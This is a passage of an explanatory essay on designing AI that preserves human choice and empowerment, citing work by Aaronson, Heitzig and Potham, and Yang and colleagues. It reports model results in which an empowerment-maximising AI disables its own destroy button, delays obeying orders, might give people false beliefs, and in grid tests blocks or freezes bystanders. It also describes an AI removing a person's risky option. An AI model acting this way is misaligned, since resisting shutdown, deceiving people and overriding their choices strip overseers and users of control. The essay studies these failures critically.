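An AI that could predict people well enough would be more like Molina's God than Boyd's. If it knew that Ruth would answer the telephone at nine but not at midnight, it could have someone call at nine. So leaving Ruth's choices open has to depend on limiting what the AI does, not on its being unable to predict them. Its designers would have to build in that limit, because nothing stops an AI from blocking a person's choices, whereas Boyd's God cannot revoke the freedom he has given.

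*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes one such limit. It proposes that AI systems should internalise an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology, in which an AI is a steward of human choice instead of a controller of outcomes. Respecting people's choices comes before even preserving life. If someone is unconscious and the AI cannot know what she would choose, it helps her, because she can refuse help later but cannot choose anything if she is dead. The AI may protect one person from another's coercion, but it never uses its power to support one person's choice against another's. It accepts legitimate human decisions to shut it down, and accepts them by default when their legitimacy is unclear.

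These rules don't clearly settle what the AI should do about Ruth. If it arranged for the call to come at nine, it would in effect decide whether she answers, though it would not override her choice. A ban on all such influence would be hard to obey, because an AI that can foresee the effects of calling at nine can also foresee those of calling at midnight or not calling at all.

### Choices that may have no probabilities

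Planners usually assign probabilities to choices they can't predict. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether some human choices might lack even well-defined probabilities. He calls this possibility "Knightian freedom", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainties without them. Aaronson leaves aside the more metaphysical questions about free will, which he thinks may be outside science.

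Chance alone is not enough for Knightian freedom. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probability that it will decay in the next hour. Chaos is not enough either, because if the small uncertainties in today's weather have definite probabilities, so do the large uncertainties in next month's.

Aaronson therefore looks for a source of uncertainty in the universe's boundary conditions, such as its initial state, instead of in its laws. He credits this idea to Carl Hoefer, Cristi Stoica and Alan Turing. As Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* explains, the universe may contain quantum states that nothing has ever measured. Measuring or trying to copy such a state destroys its original range of possibilities. Some of these states might have no definite probabilities, and Aaronson calls them freebits. If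 a freebit reached a brain cell, it could slightly alter the cell's signals, and chaotic activity in the brain could magnify the change until it affected a decision. The article adds that freebits have to be quantum states, because a machine could in principle copy anything else without disturbing it.

A machine could prove Aaronson wrong by scanning people's brains without harming them and then predicting their decisions, or giving accurate probabilities for each decision. No such machine exists, but nobody has found a freebit either. Aaronson's theory also depends on brains magnifying uncertainty from the atomic scale, which Heninger and Johnson think is plausible. But that uncertainty could follow the ordinary probabilities of quantum mechanics.

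One answer to Aaronson is that a superintelligence could always assign probabilities, by treating possibilities it knows nothing about as equally likely. But small disagreements about probabilities add up. Suppose a decision depends on how many of 40,000 freebits turn out to be 1. One AI gives each freebit a 50 per cent chance, so it is about 95 per cent sure that the total will be between 19,800 and 20,200. Another AI, with slightly different but equally reasonable assumptions, gives each a 51 per cent chance, so it is about as sure that the total will be between 20,200 and 20,600. If the freebits have no definite probabilities, neither AI has made a mistake, and we have no basis for choosing between their predictions.

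If Aaronson is right, an AI could not always calculate how well a plan would do on average. It could still calculate the worst that might happen, because that requires only a list of what people might do, not the probability of each choice.

### Removing the worst option

Suppose an AI is helping Nadia, who is leaving her job. She may retrain as a nurse (A), open a bakery (B) or sail alone across the Atlantic (C). The AI will help with whatever she chooses, and with its best help the results are worth 9, 8 and 1 out of 10. The 1 is for a voyage with the best boat and training, so a more intelligent AI would not raise it.

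If the AI judges plans by their worst case, it will favour removing C, perhaps by getting the harbour to refuse her a mooring. Removing C raises the worst case from 1 to 8.

If the AI judges plans by their average value, it must consider how likely each choice is. Suppose the chances of A, B and C are 49, 49 and 2 per cent. The average with all three open is 0.49 × 9 + 0.49 × 8 + 0.02 × 1 = 8.35. Without C, A and B are equally likely and the average is 8.5, so removing C gains only 0.15. If keeping C open is itself worth 0.5, because it matters that Nadia is free to go even if she stays, the AI keeps it open.

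| | C open | C removed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 8.35 | 8.5 |
| Worst case, counting 0.5 for keeping C open | 1.5 | 8 |
| Average, counting 0.5 for keeping C open | 8.85 | 8.5 |

The worst-case planner would remove C even if Nadia had only a one in a billion chance of choosing it. It would keep C only if her freedom to sail were worth more than 7. Demanding guarantees therefore gives an AI a reason to narrow people's freedom. By removing C, the AI can guarantee a result of at least 8 whatever Nadia chooses, just as the guide could get a strong plan by fencing off the ravine.

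The worst-case planner has no reason to stop at C, since it can guarantee a 9 by also removing the bakery. An average planner that puts no value on choice would do the same, because 9 is better than an average of 8.5. Averaging therefore protects Nadia's freedom only if the planner values that freedom. If each option after the first adds 0.5, the average planner gets its highest total, 9.35, by leaving all three open, while the worst-case planner still leaves her only the nursing course.

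The average planner doesn't need to know the exact chance, *p*, that Nadia will sail. If A and B remain equally likely, leaving C open lowers the average result by 7.5*p*, so C is worth keeping as long as *p* is below one in fifteen. An AI that knew only that *p* was under 5 per cent could still decide to leave C open. Aaronson's uncertainty would matter here only if it were so great that the AI could not tell whether *p* was above or below one in fifteen. A cautious AI might then plan for the worst case and remove C.

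Averaging has its own drawback. Among a thousand people like Nadia, about twenty would sail, and each would get a result of 1. Their families might wish the AI had been a worst-case planner. If C were releasing a deadly virus, with a value of −1,000, the average planner would remove that option too, and hardly anyone would object.

### Making people's options the goal

Some AI researchers have tried to put a value on people's options and make it all or part of an AI's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does this for assistants that complete text such as computer code. The method trains the assistant to write the longest continuation to which a language model still assigns a high enough probability, and then stop. The assistant fills in the routine code without having to work out what the programmer is trying to build, and the programmer makes the design decisions. But a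 predictable choice may still matter to the person making it, as the toddler's does.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a more general goal. The AI considers many things a person might want, without trying to learn what she actually wants, and estimates the probability that she would get each one if she tried. It squares these probabilities and adds them up, which gives roughly the number of goals she can achieve.

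Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes for certain scores 8, which the paper expresses as 3 bits of power because 8 = 2³. Because the probabilities are squared, the score depends on how reliably someone can bring about each outcome. A choice between two certain outcomes scores 2, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at a half each, scores 4 × ¼ = 1, no more than having no choice.

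The AI also allows for people's mistakes, so more options are not always better. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people are more likely to pick the option they want than any other, but a longer list gives them more chances to make a mistake. For a person who is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, two options score 1.55, six score 2.13 and twenty only 1.57. The AI would therefore offer her about six. The formula doesn't determine which six, because it gives all her possible goals equal weight.

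This AI also has a reason to make promises. In the model, people plan as though the AI will do the worst thing it has not ruled out. If it commits in advance, for example by labelling its buttons and doing what the labels say, people can use it to get what they want. The commitment is in effect a public contingency plan, which gives people more power than a secret plan with the same responses.

The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid in which a locked door separated a simulated person from her destination. The AI did not know where she wanted to go and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour without guessing what somebody wants. Because the experiment involved only one person, it did not test what happens when people's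 interests conflict.

When several people are involved, Heitzig and Potham's AI divides 1 by each person's score, adds up the results and tries to keep the total low. If one person goes from two certain options to one, the total rises by a half. Giving more options to another person who already has two would lower the total by less than a half, however many were added, so the AI would not take away the first person's last choice to benefit the second.

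This protection fails when two other people stand to gain. If each of them goes from two options to five, the total falls by 2 × (½ − ⅕) = 0.6, which outweighs the half. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of axioms. In it, a setting, ξ, controls how strongly the AI protects the people with least power. They prove that no gains to as many as 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1 others who start with the same power can outweigh the loss of someone's last choice between two options. In the 2025 paper ξ is 1, so the choice is protected against gains to one other person. To protect it against gains to the rest of humanity, ξ would have to be about 33. At that setting the AI would attend to little except the least powerful people, which is a form of worst-case planning.

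### Options that people may keep if they do not use them

An AI with this goal might still stop Nadia from sailing, to preserve her power to choose. According to Heitzig and Potham, it would give someone the means of harming herself only if it believed that she most probably wouldn't, because she could lose many later choices if she did. Nadia would lose all of hers if she drowned.

The AI has a similar reason to delay irreversible decisions. Someone who spends her savings or sells her house gives up other things she could have done, so the AI gains by leaving the decision open a little longer. In a worked example from Heitzig and Potham (2026), people give the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. By the paper's formula, obeying at once scores 0.89, asking for one confirmation scores 0.96, and asking for a second scores slightly less.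 The AI eventually obeys, because otherwise people could not get what they asked for.

The most troubling example concerns buttons that pause or destroy the AI. For most settings in the 2026 model, the AI disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the AI's help. It leaves the pause button working unless it thinks people are too likely to press one of the buttons, or its help is too valuable. In the 2025 paper, it leaves the destroy button working only if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. People could then destroy the AI only while it was confident that they would not, which is like the freedom granted by a God who reserves the power to intervene.

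Heitzig and Potham say it is not clear that such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as the AI measures it. This argument would not reassure people who wanted to destroy the AI because they thought it was measuring the wrong thing. To guard against errors in the measure, Heitzig and Potham have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. They also warn that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to interfere with one another.

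Most of these predictions come from mathematical analysis of very small models, and a few are informal hypotheses. The measure can be calculated exactly only when there are few possible situations, and it has not yet been tested on real people in large settings. The paper also warns that training could give the AI a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, in which people have more power than they really do. It calls for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

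### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that serves one person may reduce other people's options without anyone intending it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated people on a five-by-five grid. An assistant moved boxes to help one person, the user, while another, the bystander, tried to reach her own goals.

The researchers used a different measure, which they call empowerment, the amount of information a person's actions carry about the state three steps later. If the result is the same whatever she does, her empowerment is zero. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

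They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained the assistants with two aims. The first was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the second was to infer the user's goal and help her reach it.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, first aim | Bystander disempowered, second aim |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
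| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal or in a narrow gap she needed to pass through. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

The difference between the two aims was greatest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment assumed from the start that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her. If this explanation is right, planning for people's unpredictability made the assistant less likely to suppress it. Even so, the bystander lost power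 in more than a quarter of those layouts.

The percentages depend on the comparison with an assistant that moved boxes at random. The random assistant would sometimes free the trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that ignored her counted as disempowering her, even though it left her no worse off than with no assistant. The simulated bystanders also never adapted to what the assistant did, whereas real people might complain, bargain or get assistants of their own.

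Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the user's assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer of her goals. The researchers gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.
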